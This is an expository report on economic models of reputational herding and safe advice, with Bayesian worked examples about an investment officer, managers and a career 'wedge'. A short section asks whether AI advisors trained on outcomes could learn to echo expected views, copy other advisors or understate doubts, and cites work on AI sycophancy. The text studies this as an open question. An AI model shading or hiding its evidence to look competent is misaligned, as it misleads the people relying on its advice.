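# Reputational herding and conservative advice when advisors are judged by outcomes

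## The advisor, the evaluator and what an outcome reveals

Reputational herding means setting aside one's own evidence and following the expected or prevailing view to protect one's reputation. Economists have modelled it since about 1990, mostly in managers, financial analysts and other experts. They have also modelled a related habit, the preference for safe recommendations whose missed opportunities nobody sees. In this report, an advisor is a person or AI system that receives private information and gives a report or a recommendation. Even an advisor who reasons well and wants to give good advice can show both habits when their standing depends on how the advice turns out.

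### An investment officer and a popular deal

Consider an investment officer at a pension fund. Her committee is about to buy a company, and nearly everyone likes the deal. Based on public information, the deal has an 80% chance of being good. A good deal would earn the fund $10 million and a bad one would lose it $20 million. The officer has spent a month studying the company's accounts and now has doubts.

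In these models, the state is whether the deal is good or bad, which nobody knows yet. The officer's month of work has given her a signal, which is private and imperfect evidence about the state. Her ability is how accurate her signals tend to be. She makes a report, the committee takes an action, and the committee may later observe an outcome. The committee is also her evaluator and judges her ability from her report and any outcome it observes. Her reputation is the probability the committee currently assigns to her having high ability. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) begins with a similar officer and assumes, as many of these models do, that she does not know her own ability either.

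Some numbers make the case easier to follow. Suppose a high-ability officer reads deals correctly 80% of the time and a low-ability officer 60% of the time, and the committee thinks she is equally likely to be either. Her reputation is then 0.5 and her expected accuracy is 70%. Her signal on this deal is "bad". A good deal produces that signal 30% of the time and a bad deal 70% of the time, so by Bayes' rule her probability that the deal is good is

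(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63.

She still thinks the deal is more likely good than bad, but at 63% the purchase would lose about $1 million on average, while at 80% it would earn $4 million. Her evidence is strong enough to change the right decision, and the fund would want to hear it.

### How a reputation moves

Suppose the officer reports her signal honestly, the committee expects her to, and the committee will learn the state whichever way it votes, perhaps because a rival buys the company if the fund does not. If her report proves correct, her reputation becomes

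(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

If it proves wrong, the same calculation with the error rates gives

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.33.

A mistake lowers the committee's opinion of her by 0.17 and a success raises it by only 0.07, but success is likelier, so speaking up doesn't hurt her reputation on average. Before she reports, the committee expects her to be right 70% of the time, so its expected opinion after the outcome is 0.7 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.5, the same as its current opinion. This holds for any evaluator who reasons by Bayes' rule. If the committee could predict that its opinion of her would rise, it would already have raised it. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

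The officer, however, knows which signal she received, and the committee does not. Her signal contradicts a view that is usually right, so she gives herself only a 37% chance of being correct. Her expected reputation after an honest report is 0.42, although the average across all the signals she might have received is still 0.5. Most of the loss comes before the outcome is known. A high-ability officer would get a "bad" signal on such a popular deal 32% of the time and a low-ability officer 44% of the time, so the committee lowers her reputation to 0.42 as soon as she dissents. If she had agreed with everyone, the committee would have raised it to 0.55.

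Other kinds of private knowledge work the same way. In an example from *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to show a five one time in five instead of one in six. If the die is loaded, a single throw will usually lower her suspicion, because most throws are not fives. On average, though, her probability rises slightly, to 10.06%. Predicting this rise requires knowing that the die is loaded, which Alice does not. By the same logic, an advisor who knows she is able can expect her reputation to improve, here from 0.50 to 0.52 with one honest report. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) proves a similar result for people who simply disagree. Under some conditions on the information, a person expects better evidence to pull someone else's belief toward her own starting belief.

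### Three things an advisor can be paid for

How the officer is paid also matters a great deal. An employer could pay her for the result of the action, the accuracy of a stated probability, or the evaluator's opinion of her. These are easy to confuse because all three depend on the outcome.

Payment for the result means a share of what the fund gains or loses. If she bears losses in the same proportion as gains, she wants what the fund wants: to buy whenever the chance of success exceeds 20 / (10 + 20), or about 67%. Her 63% falls short, so she advises against the deal. (A bonus for gains with no share of the losses would have her recommending everything.)

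Payment for accuracy uses a proper scoring rule, a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the probability she believes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) credits the idea to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. Under Brier's rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. If the officer believes 63% and says so, her expected penalty is about 0.233. It would be 0.261 if she repeated the popular 80%, and 0.25 if she said 50%. She therefore does best to report what she believes, even when it is unpopular, and the committee can decide how to use her forecast.

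Most careers reward people according to what evaluators think of them. The fund promotes people it believes to be able, and other funds hire them. Today's results change what others believe about a person's ability, and so change that person's future rewards. Economists call the resulting incentives career concerns. When a report affects the advisor's rewards only by changing how well informed the advisor is thought to be, they call it reputational cheap talk.

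The profit share and the Brier penalty depend only on what the officer said or the fund did, and on what then happened. Reputation also depends on what the committee believes about how officers behave. If the committee believed that officers simply echo the popular view, it would learn nothing from her agreement, and her reputation would stay at 0.5 whether the deal made money or lost it. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008), a survey of the economic theory, draws a similar distinction between experts who face a decision-maker and care about the action taken, and experts who face an evaluator and care about the grade.

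Real jobs combine these rewards, as does the model by Lukyanov and colleagues. The advisor's gains and losses are proportional to the organisation's, but the advisor also receives a payoff that rises with reputation. Without that payoff, the advisor and the organisation would agree on every project, so any disagreement must come from the advisor's concern for reputation.

### What the outcome leaves out

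All three rewards depend on the outcome, which is an unreliable measure of the quality of the advice. If the officer's month of work had supported the deal, she would have put its probability of success at about 90%, and recommending it would plainly have been right. About one such recommendation in ten would still have lost $20 million. An evaluator who cannot see her evidence cannot tell that loss from one caused by careless advice.

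People also blame decision-makers for bad luck when they can see the evidence behind the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, along with all the information the physician had. In one, a heart operation would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision to operate 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger gap of about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations.

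This bias differs from the updating in the officer's case. A committee that lowers her reputation to 0.33 after a mistake is reasoning correctly, because it never saw her signal and the mistake is evidence about her ability. Baron and Hershey also accept outcomes as fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. The models in this literature generally assume that evaluators update correctly, so outcome bias would add to the distortions in those models.

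The other gap in the record is the outcome of the action that nobody took. If the fund turns the deal down and no rival steps in, the committee never finds out whether the officer saved it $20 million or cost it $10 million. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) gives similar examples, including an innovative procedure that a doctor did not recommend and a product that a company never launched. This is the basis for the distinction between safe advice, which leads to an action that reveals little about whether the advisor was right, and risky advice, which leads to a visible success or failure. The problem doesn't arise in every setting, since a share that a fund declines to buy still has a price the next day, and a weather forecast can be checked whatever anyone does about it. Whether a model lets the evaluator see the outcome of the unchosen action affects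 its results.

Even a proper scoring rule can fail to reward honesty when some outcomes are never observed. Suppose the officer must forecast two deals, and the committee buys the one with the higher stated chance of success and scores her only on that deal. She believes that deal A has a 50% chance and deal B a 10% chance. If she says so, the fund buys A and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she says 5% for A and 10% for B, the fund buys B and her expected penalty is only 0.09, because she is nearly sure that B will fail. The scoring rule therefore gives her a reason to steer the fund into the worse deal. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes the general problem that only one decision is carried out, so only one of her forecasts can be checked, and an ordinary scoring rule no longer ensures that she reports truthfully.

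### Two reasons to follow the crowd

Following others is often sensible and need not involve reputation. In statistical herding, people follow others because the others' choices carry enough information to outweigh their own signal. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, illustrate this with people who choose in turn and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. Once the first two have adopted something, the third does best to adopt it too, even if her own evidence points the other way, and everyone after her is in the same position. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, calculate that when each signal is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.434, hardly better than the 0.45 of a person deciding alone. A rough way to tell statistical from reputational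 herding is to ask whether the person would still follow if nobody ever learned what she had advised. The officer is right to let the popular view raise her estimate to 63%, but if she then recommends the purchase to protect her name, she is engaging in reputational herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma stress that the two are very hard to separate in market data.

### From Keynes to the formal models

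The idea predates the models. In *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), Keynes remarked that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." He was writing about long-term investors, who he thought attract the most criticism wherever committees, boards or banks manage the money. In his view, success only confirms the general belief that they are rash, and they receive little mercy if they fail. Taken literally, his remark goes further than the arithmetic above, because it implies that evaluators would hold even a correct dissent against the officer. In the arithmetic, a correct dissent earns her exactly as much as a correct agreement, and she suffers for dissenting because she is more likely to be wrong.

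A formal treatment took almost fifty years. Eugene Fama had argued in 1980 that managers' concern for their reputations would by itself keep them working hard. Bengt Holmström modelled that argument in a 1982 paper, reprinted in 1999, and found that it holds only under narrow assumptions. He also showed that the same concern can distort which investments managers propose. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, note that Keynes's remark motivated Scharfstein and Stein (1990), who modelled managers copying one another in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole found in 1996 that managers may at first exaggerate their own information instead. In 2006, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen set out how little an advisor who wants to look well informed can credibly say.

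### The question for AI advisors

These models all describe people with careers, but AI developers now train advisors directly on outcomes. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a reward based on the Brier score. This is an outcome reward, a training signal computed from what happened after the advice, without any judgment of the advisor's ability. The companies that sell AI systems may still care about such judgments. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its system to look as reliable as advertised to a user who does not know how reliable it is. The question is whether an AI advisor trained on outcomes would learn to say what people already expect, copy other advisors and favour safe actions,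 or whether it would learn those habits only if its reward also depended on looking competent.

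## Why advisors report what is already expected and copy each other

The investment officer had a reason to hide her doubts. After an honest "bad" report on a deal with an 80% chance of being good, she expected her reputation to fall from 0.5 to 0.42. If she had said "good" and the committee had believed her, she would have expected 0.48. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) works out when this incentive makes honest advice impossible. The officer's numbers exactly fit the paper's first model, which has two states, two signals and two levels of ability.

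### When an honest report is credible

In the model, ability is a number t between 0 and 1. The advisor's signal reveals the state with probability t and is otherwise a fair coin toss, so it is right with probability t + (1 − t)/2, or (1 + t)/2. An officer who reads deals correctly 80% of the time has t = 0.6, and one who is right 60% of the time has t = 0.2. Nobody knows which kind she is, so her incentives depend on average ability, written Et. Here Et is 0.4, and her signal is right with probability (1 + Et)/2 = 0.7.

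Suppose the evaluator believes that she reports honestly. A correct report then raises her reputation to 0.57 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.33, whether the report was "good" or "bad". If she cares only about her reputation, she will give whichever report is more likely to prove correct, and this may not be the one her signal supports. Let q be the prior, the probability that the deal is good given what everyone knows. After a bad signal, she thinks the deal is good with probability

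0.3q / (0.3q + 0.7(1 − q)),

which exceeds one half as soon as q exceeds 0.7. She then does better to say "good". By the same reasoning, an advisor with a good signal would rather say "bad" when q is below 0.3. Honest reporting of both signals therefore requires

(1 − Et)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + Et)/2.

The advisor reports honestly only if the popular view is no more reliable than the advisor's own signal. With Et = 0.4, the honest range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so the officer's deal, at 0.8, lies outside it.

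The committee can do this arithmetic too, so an officer known to echo the popular view keeps a reputation of 0.5. Economists look for an equilibrium, in which the advisor does the best she can given the evaluator's beliefs, and those beliefs correctly describe her behaviour. Outside the honest range, the evaluator learns nothing from the advisor in any equilibrium. The officer doesn't gain from hiding her signal, since she could expect 0.48 only while the committee believed her reports. She can't fix this by regaining the committee's trust, because she would then be tempted to hide her signal again.

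Inside the range, advisors can report honestly, but other equilibria also exist. An uninformative equilibrium always exists, because an advisor whose reports are ignored has no reason to make them informative. There is also a partly honest equilibrium in which, at a prior of 0.55, an advisor with a good signal reports it, but one with a bad signal does so only 40% of the time. The rest of this section assumes the most informative equilibrium, as is usual, so the herding it describes arises even when advisors are as forthcoming as their incentives allow.

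### How a second advisor comes to copy the first

Now suppose several advisors report publicly, one after another, on a deal with a prior of 0.55. Each has an average ability of 0.4. Their signals are independent given the state, so a wrong signal for one advisor doesn't make a wrong signal for another more likely.

The first advisor is well inside the honest range. A good signal would lift her probability that the deal is good to

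(0.55 × 0.7) / (0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3) ≈ 0.74,

and a bad signal would lower it to 0.34. Since either signal decides which report is more likely to be right, she reports honestly.

Suppose the first advisor says "good". Everyone believes her, so the second advisor starts from a 0.74 probability that the deal is good, which is above the limit of 0.7. If the second advisor's own signal is bad, the two signals cancel and her probability returns to 0.55, so she still thinks the deal is more likely good than bad. With an evaluator who trusted her, she would expect a reputation of 0.46 from saying "good" and 0.44 from saying "bad", so she says "good" despite her bad signal.

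The evaluator expects this and learns nothing from her report. Public belief stays at 0.74, so every later advisor is in the same position as the second, and one signal determines the advice of the whole panel, however many advisors it has.

The panel can also herd on "bad", though less easily. If the first advisor says "bad", belief falls to 0.34, which is still inside the range, so the second advisor reports honestly. If she says "good", belief returns to 0.55. If she also says "bad", it falls to 0.18, and every later advisor says "bad". Because "good" was slightly more likely at the start, one "good" report from 0.55 is enough to start a herd, whereas a herd on "bad" takes two "bad" reports in a row. Across all possible sequences, the panel settles on "good" with probability 0.38 when the deal is bad, and on "bad" with probability 0.11 when it is good. It is wrong about 23% of the time,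 compared with 30% for a single honest advisor. If everyone reported honestly, a long enough panel would almost never be wrong.

The second advisor's best action does not depend on her private information, a situation Bikhchandani and colleagues call an information cascade. People in their basic model have no reputation to protect, but with two signals the calculation is the same.

### Two managers who share the blame

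The best-known model of reputational herding, by Scharfstein and Stein, concerns the borderline case where the prior is exactly 0.5. A "good" report from the first advisor then raises belief to 0.7, the top of the honest range. A bad signal brings the second advisor's belief back to 0.5, where either report gives the same expected reputation.

Their model has two managers, A and B, who decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either "smart" or "dumb", and neither knows which he is. A smart manager receives a signal that carries information about the investment, while a dumb manager receives only noise. B sees A's decision before making his own. Later, employers in the labour market see both decisions and learn whether the investment was good, then revise their opinion of each manager's ability. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that smart and dumb managers receive good signals equally often,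 so a manager's signal tells him nothing about his own ability. When signals are symmetric, this assumption holds only if the prior probability that the investment is good is 0.5.

Their key assumption is that two smart managers receive the same signal, while the signals of any other pair are independent given the state. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains the reasoning in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides on the model. Part of an investment's value is unpredictable for everyone. Smart managers observe pieces of the same truth, so whatever misleads one of them tends to mislead the others, while dumb managers make unrelated errors. Under this assumption, two managers whose signals disagree cannot both be smart.

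Suppose that smart managers are right 90% of the time, that dumb ones are right 50% of the time, and that the two kinds are equally common. The average is 70%, as before. A has invested, and the market expects B to follow his own signal. Bayes' rule then gives these values for B's reputation once the result is known:

| | B invests too | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| B's decision proves right | 0.66 | 0.60 |
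| B's decision proves wrong | 0.33 | 0.07 |

If B gets a bad signal, he thinks the investment is equally likely to be good or bad. His expected reputation is 0.50 if he follows A and 0.33 if he declines, so he follows. If smart managers' errors were independent, B's reputation would be 0.64 when he was right and 0.17 when he was wrong, whatever A had done, so his expected reputation would be 0.40 whether he followed or declined.

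Most of the advantage of following comes from the bottom row of the table. A mistake damages B's reputation much less when A has made it too, because the market knows that smart managers are sometimes wrong together. Scharfstein and Stein call this sharing the blame. A correct dissent also earns slightly less than a correct agreement, which partly supports Keynes's remark about failing conventionally. But B would much rather succeed alone, at 0.60, than fail along with A, at 0.33, and he copies A because he might fail alone.

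Once the market expects B to copy A, it learns nothing about B from his decision, and his reputation stays at 0.5. Moreno de Barreda notes that B could equally well do the opposite of A every time, because the market would learn nothing from that either. Scharfstein and Stein assume that B follows whichever pattern is better for the investors. The theory therefore predicts the loss of B's information more firmly than it predicts whether he will copy A or do the opposite.

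### The dispute over correlated errors

Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding depends on smart managers' errors being correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen disputed this in a 2000 comment. Their main argument is in the example that starts from a prior of 0.55, where the second advisor copies the first even though all the signals are independent. She is indifferent only when the prior is exactly 0.5, and that is the only case in which herding in the two-signal model requires correlation.

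The comment also shows that the borderline case is fragile. A signal cannot be uninformative about ability for both managers, because A's decision changes the odds that B starts from. And if managers can also receive a third signal that contains no information, B strictly prefers to hide a bad signal after A has announced a good one, even with a prior of 0.5 and independent signals.

Scharfstein and Stein replied in the same issue of the journal, using a strong definition of herding in which the second manager always ignores his own information and follows the first. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) later gave an example with independent signals and a prior of 0.5 that also meets this definition.

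Correlated errors do matter in some settings. If two managers are judging unrelated projects, B learns nothing about his own project from A's decision, so only correlated errors could lead him to copy A. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that it is hard to see why the errors would be correlated. Herding also requires correlated errors in an example where some advisors might receive conclusive evidence, because with independent errors an advisor who had proof would always report it.

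In another case, the advisor has some private evidence about her own ability. With the 90% and 50% managers, suppose B privately thinks he has a 63% chance of being smart, while the market thinks 50%. He would dissent if errors were independent and copy if smart managers always erred together. At 58% he would copy in both cases and at 70% in neither. (Advisors who know their ability well may even exaggerate their disagreement, which a later section covers.)

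On balance, the comment makes the stronger case, that herding does not require correlated errors, but sharing the blame is still a separate influence. An earlier report always changes what the next advisor believes about the state. When advisors' errors are correlated, it also changes what the evaluator will conclude from a success or failure.

### Why small lies are harder to prevent

The two-signal model makes honesty easier to sustain than it usually is, because an advisor in the model can lie only by claiming the opposite of their evidence. Most evidence comes in degrees, so an advisor can shade it slightly.

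An economist is forecasting growth. The public expects 2%, while her own analysis, taken alone, points to 4%. She gives the two equal weight and thinks 3% most likely. Once the actual figure is known, the evaluator will judge her by how close her analysis came to it. Since she expects growth of about 3%, she wants the evaluator to think her analysis pointed to 3%. An analysis that pointed to 4% would probably look like noise. An economist whose analysis pointed to 3% would forecast 2.5%, so she reports 2.5% instead of 3%.

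An evaluator who expected this could try to correct for it and recover the original 4%, but the economist would then want to shade her forecast again. No amount of shading is stable as long as the evaluator can recover her exact signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen find this pattern in a version of the model with bell-shaped distributions. If the public's belief has a single symmetric peak, an advisor whose signal differs from the peak wants to shift her report toward it.

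Their general result covers a much wider class of models. If signals vary continuously and the evaluator can learn something about ability by comparing a signal with the outcome, then honest reporting over any interval of signals, however short, is impossible for almost all priors and almost all ways of rewarding reputation. "Almost all" here means that an arbitrarily small change to the prior or the reward can make honest reporting impossible where it was possible, but a small enough change will not make it possible where it was impossible.

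An advisor will report honestly only if she can't gain by moving her report slightly up or down. With two possible signals, honesty is usually strictly better than lying. With a continuum of signals, the marginal gain from a small lie must be exactly zero at every signal, and almost any change to the prior breaks this condition.

*Reputational cheap talk* describes two exceptions. In one, the advisor learns either the exact state or a meaningless number, without knowing which. Any figure other than her own has no chance of being exactly right, so she reports her own. In the other, nobody has any prior idea of the state. The possible states lie around a circle and are all equally likely, so the advisor has no expected value to move towards. Neither case resembles ordinary professional advice, where people usually have some expectation and evidence is rarely either perfect or worthless.

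### Direction survives and intensity is lost

An advisor who cannot be fully honest may still be able to say something useful. Earlier two-signal models could not show how much, because in them full honesty is possible whenever the advisor can convey any information at all. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002), a working-paper version of the later article, points this out and lets the strength of the evidence vary in order to study partial honesty.

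In their model a signal s can lie anywhere from −1, the strongest bad news, to 1, the strongest good news. The state x has the same range. For an advisor of ability t, the density of signal s is

(1 + stx)/2.

An advisor with no ability is equally likely to receive any signal. For an able one, good states make high signals more common and bad states make low signals more common. She may use any vocabulary she likes, including exact numbers. The evaluator works out what each message means from the average signal, m, of the advisors who would send it. After rescaling, the reputational payoff from that message is

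mx / (1 + mxEt).

The payoff is positive when the message and the state have the same sign and negative when they differ, but losses grow faster than gains as the message gets stronger. Suppose Et = 0.5 and the state is either 1 or −1. A message that means m = 0.5 has a payoff of 0.40 if it is right and −0.67 if it is wrong. For a message that means m = 1, the payoffs are 0.67 and −2. If the prior is even and an advisor receives the strongest possible good signal, she is 75% sure that the state is good. Her expected payoff is zero if she reports her signal in full and about 0.13 if she claims evidence half as strong, so even an advisor with the best evidence does better by understating it.

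Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that at most two distinct messages are possible in equilibrium. Advisors with signals above some cutoff send one, and advisors with signals below it send the other. An officer can convey that her evidence is on the bad side of the cutoff, but not whether she has a faint doubt or has found fraud in the accounts.

When the prior is balanced, advisors can use at most two messages. For any two messages in use, an advisor with some signal between their meanings must be indifferent between them. Algebraically, this is possible only if the lower message has a negative meaning and the higher one a positive meaning. With three messages, the middle one would need a positive meaning because it is higher than the lowest, and a negative meaning because it is lower than the highest, which is impossible.

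Often advice does not reveal even the direction of an advisor's signal. When the prior leans far enough towards good states, every advisor wants to claim a more favourable signal than she has, so no advice is credible. In the continuous model with two states and average ability Et = 0.5, informative advice is possible only if the prior lies between about 0.493 and 0.507. In the binary model with the same average ability, the range is 0.25 to 0.75. Part of the difference is due to the many weak signals in the continuous model, where an average advisor's signal points in the right direction only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% in the binary model. But if advisors received only a direction, with 62.5% accuracy, honesty would still be possible for priors from 0.375 to 0.625. In the continuous model, no advisor is credible when the prior is below one third or above two thirds, however good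 her reputation.

Herding follows almost immediately. With a prior of 0.5, Et = 0.5 and independent signals, the first advisor reports which side of zero her signal is on. A favourable report raises the belief to 0.625, which is far outside the credible range, so the second advisor and all later ones give the same report. With more possible states, several advisors may give informative reports before herding begins. Under mild conditions, though, only a finite number ever do, and learning stops before anyone knows the state.

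The paper describes its two-message result as quite special. In another of its examples, noise tends to produce extreme signals, which makes a moderate report more attractive, and three messages survive. With normal distributions, an advisor can always credibly say whether her signal is above or below the public's expectation, however firm that expectation is. The limit of two messages and the extreme narrowness of the credible range therefore depend on the model's assumptions, while the loss of detail in advisors' reports is much more general.

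### When the copying does harm

In these equilibria, the evaluator knows what each report means, and beliefs based on the reports are right on average. But the reports contain less than the advisors know, so the people who use the advice decide with less information, and future employers learn less about which advisors are able. The advisors gain nothing on average if rewards are proportional to reputation, because their expected reputation is the same in every equilibrium.

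This also makes the theory hard to test. It predicts that an advisor's private evidence would improve a forecast that already takes her report into account, but outsiders rarely see that evidence. Experimenters do see it in laboratory studies, where they give advisors the evidence themselves.

Whether the lost information changes a decision depends on the stakes. In the example of the deal that starts with a 55% chance of success, suppose again that a good deal earns the pension fund $10 million and a bad one loses it $20 million. After the first advisor says "good", the chance of success is 74%, and buying is worth about $2.2 million on average. If the second advisor has a bad signal, the true chance is only 55%, and buying would lose $3.5 million on average. The fund would cancel if it knew this, but she says "good" and the purchase goes ahead. She has a bad signal about 40% of the time,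 so hiding it costs the fund an average of $1.4 million.

If a bad deal lost only $10 million, the fund would buy at 55% anyway, and knowing the second advisor's signal would not change its decision. More generally, according to the 2000 comment, when the second advisor in the binary model copies a favourable first report, the copying is inefficient if the investment would lose money at the starting prior.

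The two cases differ because the advisor and the fund use different thresholds. To protect her reputation, the advisor asks only whether the deal is more likely good than bad, so her threshold is 50%. The fund's threshold depends on its possible gains and losses, and is 67% here. When possible gains and losses are equal, the thresholds are the same, and in the two-signal model reputational herding produces the same choices as statistical herding. A long panel would still waste information then, but so would people investing their own money.

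Concern for reputation can even help, as the comment also notes. Suppose a good deal earns $20 million and a bad one loses $5 million, so that buying pays whenever the chance of success exceeds 20%. Starting from a prior of 0.5, a person investing her own money would buy even after a bad signal, because the chance of success would still be 30%. She would buy whichever signal she received, so nobody watching could learn what it was. An advisor guarding her reputation would report the bad signal honestly, because the deal is more likely to fail than succeed. Protecting a reputation and serving the employer are separate aims, so concern for reputation can either help or hurt the employer.

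### What the results assume

These models assume that the advisor doesn't know her own ability, cannot prove what her signal was, and cares only about her reputation. Ottaviani and Sørensen let her care about the decision as well, and still find that she conveys at most two different messages if she puts enough weight on reputation.

*Reputational cheap talk* describes a natural case in which competition does not change what advisors report, even though having rivals might seem to give them a reason to stand out. Several advisors with independent signals report at the same time, and each wants the evaluator to think that she is able and her rivals are not. Because her report cannot change what the evaluator thinks of the others, she reports just as she would alone. The proof does not cover contests in which the advisor with the highest reputation takes everything.

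Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a contest of that kind and reach a different result. A judge must pick one of two speakers. One knows the state, the other knows nothing, and the judge has only rough evidence of her own. When both messages fit that evidence, she has no reason to prefer either speaker. If she then tosses a coin, the speakers are again drawn towards expected claims. If she favours the more extreme message, they are not, and the informed speaker does best to tell the truth. Their model differs from Ottaviani and Sørensen's in several ways, including that exactly one speaker is informed, but they attribute the different result mainly to the judge's choice. A rule for breaking ties cannot benefit an advisor who wants the evaluator's good opinion for its own sake.

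The models in this section also assume that the evaluator eventually learns the state, whatever the advisor says. Scharfstein and Stein added this assumption, which Holmström's earlier model did not make. The assumption fits the pension fund poorly, since the fund may never learn how a rejected deal would have turned out. In the binary model, a wrong "bad" report hurts the officer as much as a wrong "good" one only because the committee discovers both mistakes.

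## Why safe advice protects a reputation

If the investment officer recommends a deal and it loses $20 million, the committee can trace the loss to her recommendation, but there is usually no record of a deal that nobody proposed.

When the evaluator learns the state only after risky advice, an advisor may hold back projects she believes are worthwhile, even if she shares the organisation's aims and is risk-neutral. The herding models leave out this asymmetry in what the evaluator learns.

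Her gains and losses in reputation still cancel out across all the projects she recommends, but the ones she is least sure about are a problem.

### Holmström's manager who never invests

Holmström gave a simple example in his 1982 paper on career concerns. A manager is considering a project that will either gain or lose $1 million. If he has no talent, it succeeds half the time. If he is talented, it succeeds with probability s, which only he observes. Every value of s between 0 and 100% is equally likely beforehand. Nobody, including the manager, knows whether he is talented, and in this version there is a 50% chance that he is. His future wage is proportional to his reputation, and he does not mind risk.

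The firm wants him to invest whenever s is above 50%. If he declines, his reputation stays at 0.5, because a low s reflects the project, not his talent.

Suppose employers expect the manager to follow the firm's rule. The values of s at which he invests then average 75%, so a talented manager's investments succeed 75% of the time and an untalented manager's 50%. By Bayes' rule, a success raises his reputation to 0.60 and a failure lowers it to 0.33. If s is just above 50%, he has an even chance of success and expects a reputation of 0.47, so he does better to decline. Given what employers believe, he would invest only if s were at least 75%.

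Employers can work this out too, and their new expectations change what a success or failure tells them:

| Lowest s at which employers expect him to invest | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Lowest s at which he would invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 75% |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 87.5% |
| 87.5% | 0.65 | 0.11 | 93.75% |

In each row, the advisor demands a value halfway between what employers expect and 100%. Employers cannot see s, so they judge every investment as if it were average. He expects an average investment to leave his reputation unchanged and a weaker one to lower it, so he wants to drop every investment below his own average. Dropping them raises the average, so more investments fall below it, and this continues until he never invests.

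Holmström compared this to George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot judge quality will pay only what an average car is worth, so the owners of good cars don't sell. In the manager's case, the weaker projects disappear first, although many are worth doing.

The result depends on the manager being unable to prove what he knows. In a companion example, he can show his superiors the odds, and employers judge each investment by its own odds. His expected reputation is then 0.5 for every project. A risk-neutral manager has no reason to avoid any of them, so he may as well propose the one the firm would choose. A risk-averse manager still prefers to propose nothing, because any investment makes his future wage uncertain.

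### The career wedge

In Holmström's model, the manager cares only about his reputation. Lukyanov and colleagues model an advisor who cares about her reputation but also has a stake in the project, and find that she withholds some worthwhile projects but not all.

In their model a project is equally likely to be good or bad. The advisor sees a signal x between 0 and 1, and higher values favour a good project. If her ability is a, the density of her signal is

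1 + a(2x − 1) for a good project, and 1 − a(2x − 1) for a bad one.

An advisor's ability is h if she is the high-ability type and l if she is the low-ability type. Neither she nor the evaluator knows her type, and her reputation ρ is the probability that it is high. Her expected ability is therefore b = ρh + (1 − ρ)l, and her confidence that the project is good after seeing x is the probability (1 − b)/2 + bx.

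Suppose she gives risky advice when x is at least some cutoff z, and the organisation always carries it out. An advisor of ability a sees a signal above z with probability (1 − z)(1 + az) if the project is good and (1 − z)(1 − az) if it is bad. Bayes' rule then gives her reputation:

- after a success, ρ(1 + hz)/(1 + bz)
- after a failure, ρ(1 − hz)/(1 − bz)
- after safe advice, ρ.

Safe advice doesn't change an advisor's reputation because good and bad projects are equally common. High-ability and low-ability advisors are therefore equally likely to see a signal below z, the cutoff for recommending a project, so not recommending one provides no evidence about ability.

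If ρ = 0.5, h = 0.8 and l = 0.2, then b = 0.5. If the organisation gains as much from a good project as it loses from a bad one, it wants every project with more than a 50% chance of success, so its preferred cutoff is z = 0.5. With this cutoff, the advisor's reputation becomes 0.56 after a success and 0.40 after a failure. At the cutoff, success and failure are equally likely, so she expects a reputation of 0.48 if she gives risky advice but keeps 0.50 if she gives safe advice.

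The difference of 0.02 is the career wedge, the reputation an advisor at the margin expects to lose by recommending the risky action instead of the safe one. It has the same source as the manager's problem. The projects she recommends succeed 62.5% of the time on average, and the evaluator's updating is fair for that average. Her marginal project succeeds only 50% of the time. The wedge equals the gap between average and marginal confidence multiplied by the gap between the two reputations, or 0.125 × 0.16 = 0.02. In general it is

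ρ(1 − ρ)(h − l)bz(1 − z) / (1 − b²z²),

which is positive for every cutoff strictly between 0 and 1. If she had no stake in the project, she would therefore raise her cutoff again and again, and her advice would unravel as the manager's investments did.

Let γ be the value she places on reputation, so the wedge reduces her payoff by 0.02γ. Suppose she also gains 0.1γ when a project succeeds and loses 0.1γ when it fails. At 50% confidence, these gains and losses average zero, so she gives the safe advice because of the wedge. Their expected value rises with her confidence and equals the wedge at a cutoff of about z = 0.68, where both are about 0.018γ and her confidence is about 59%.

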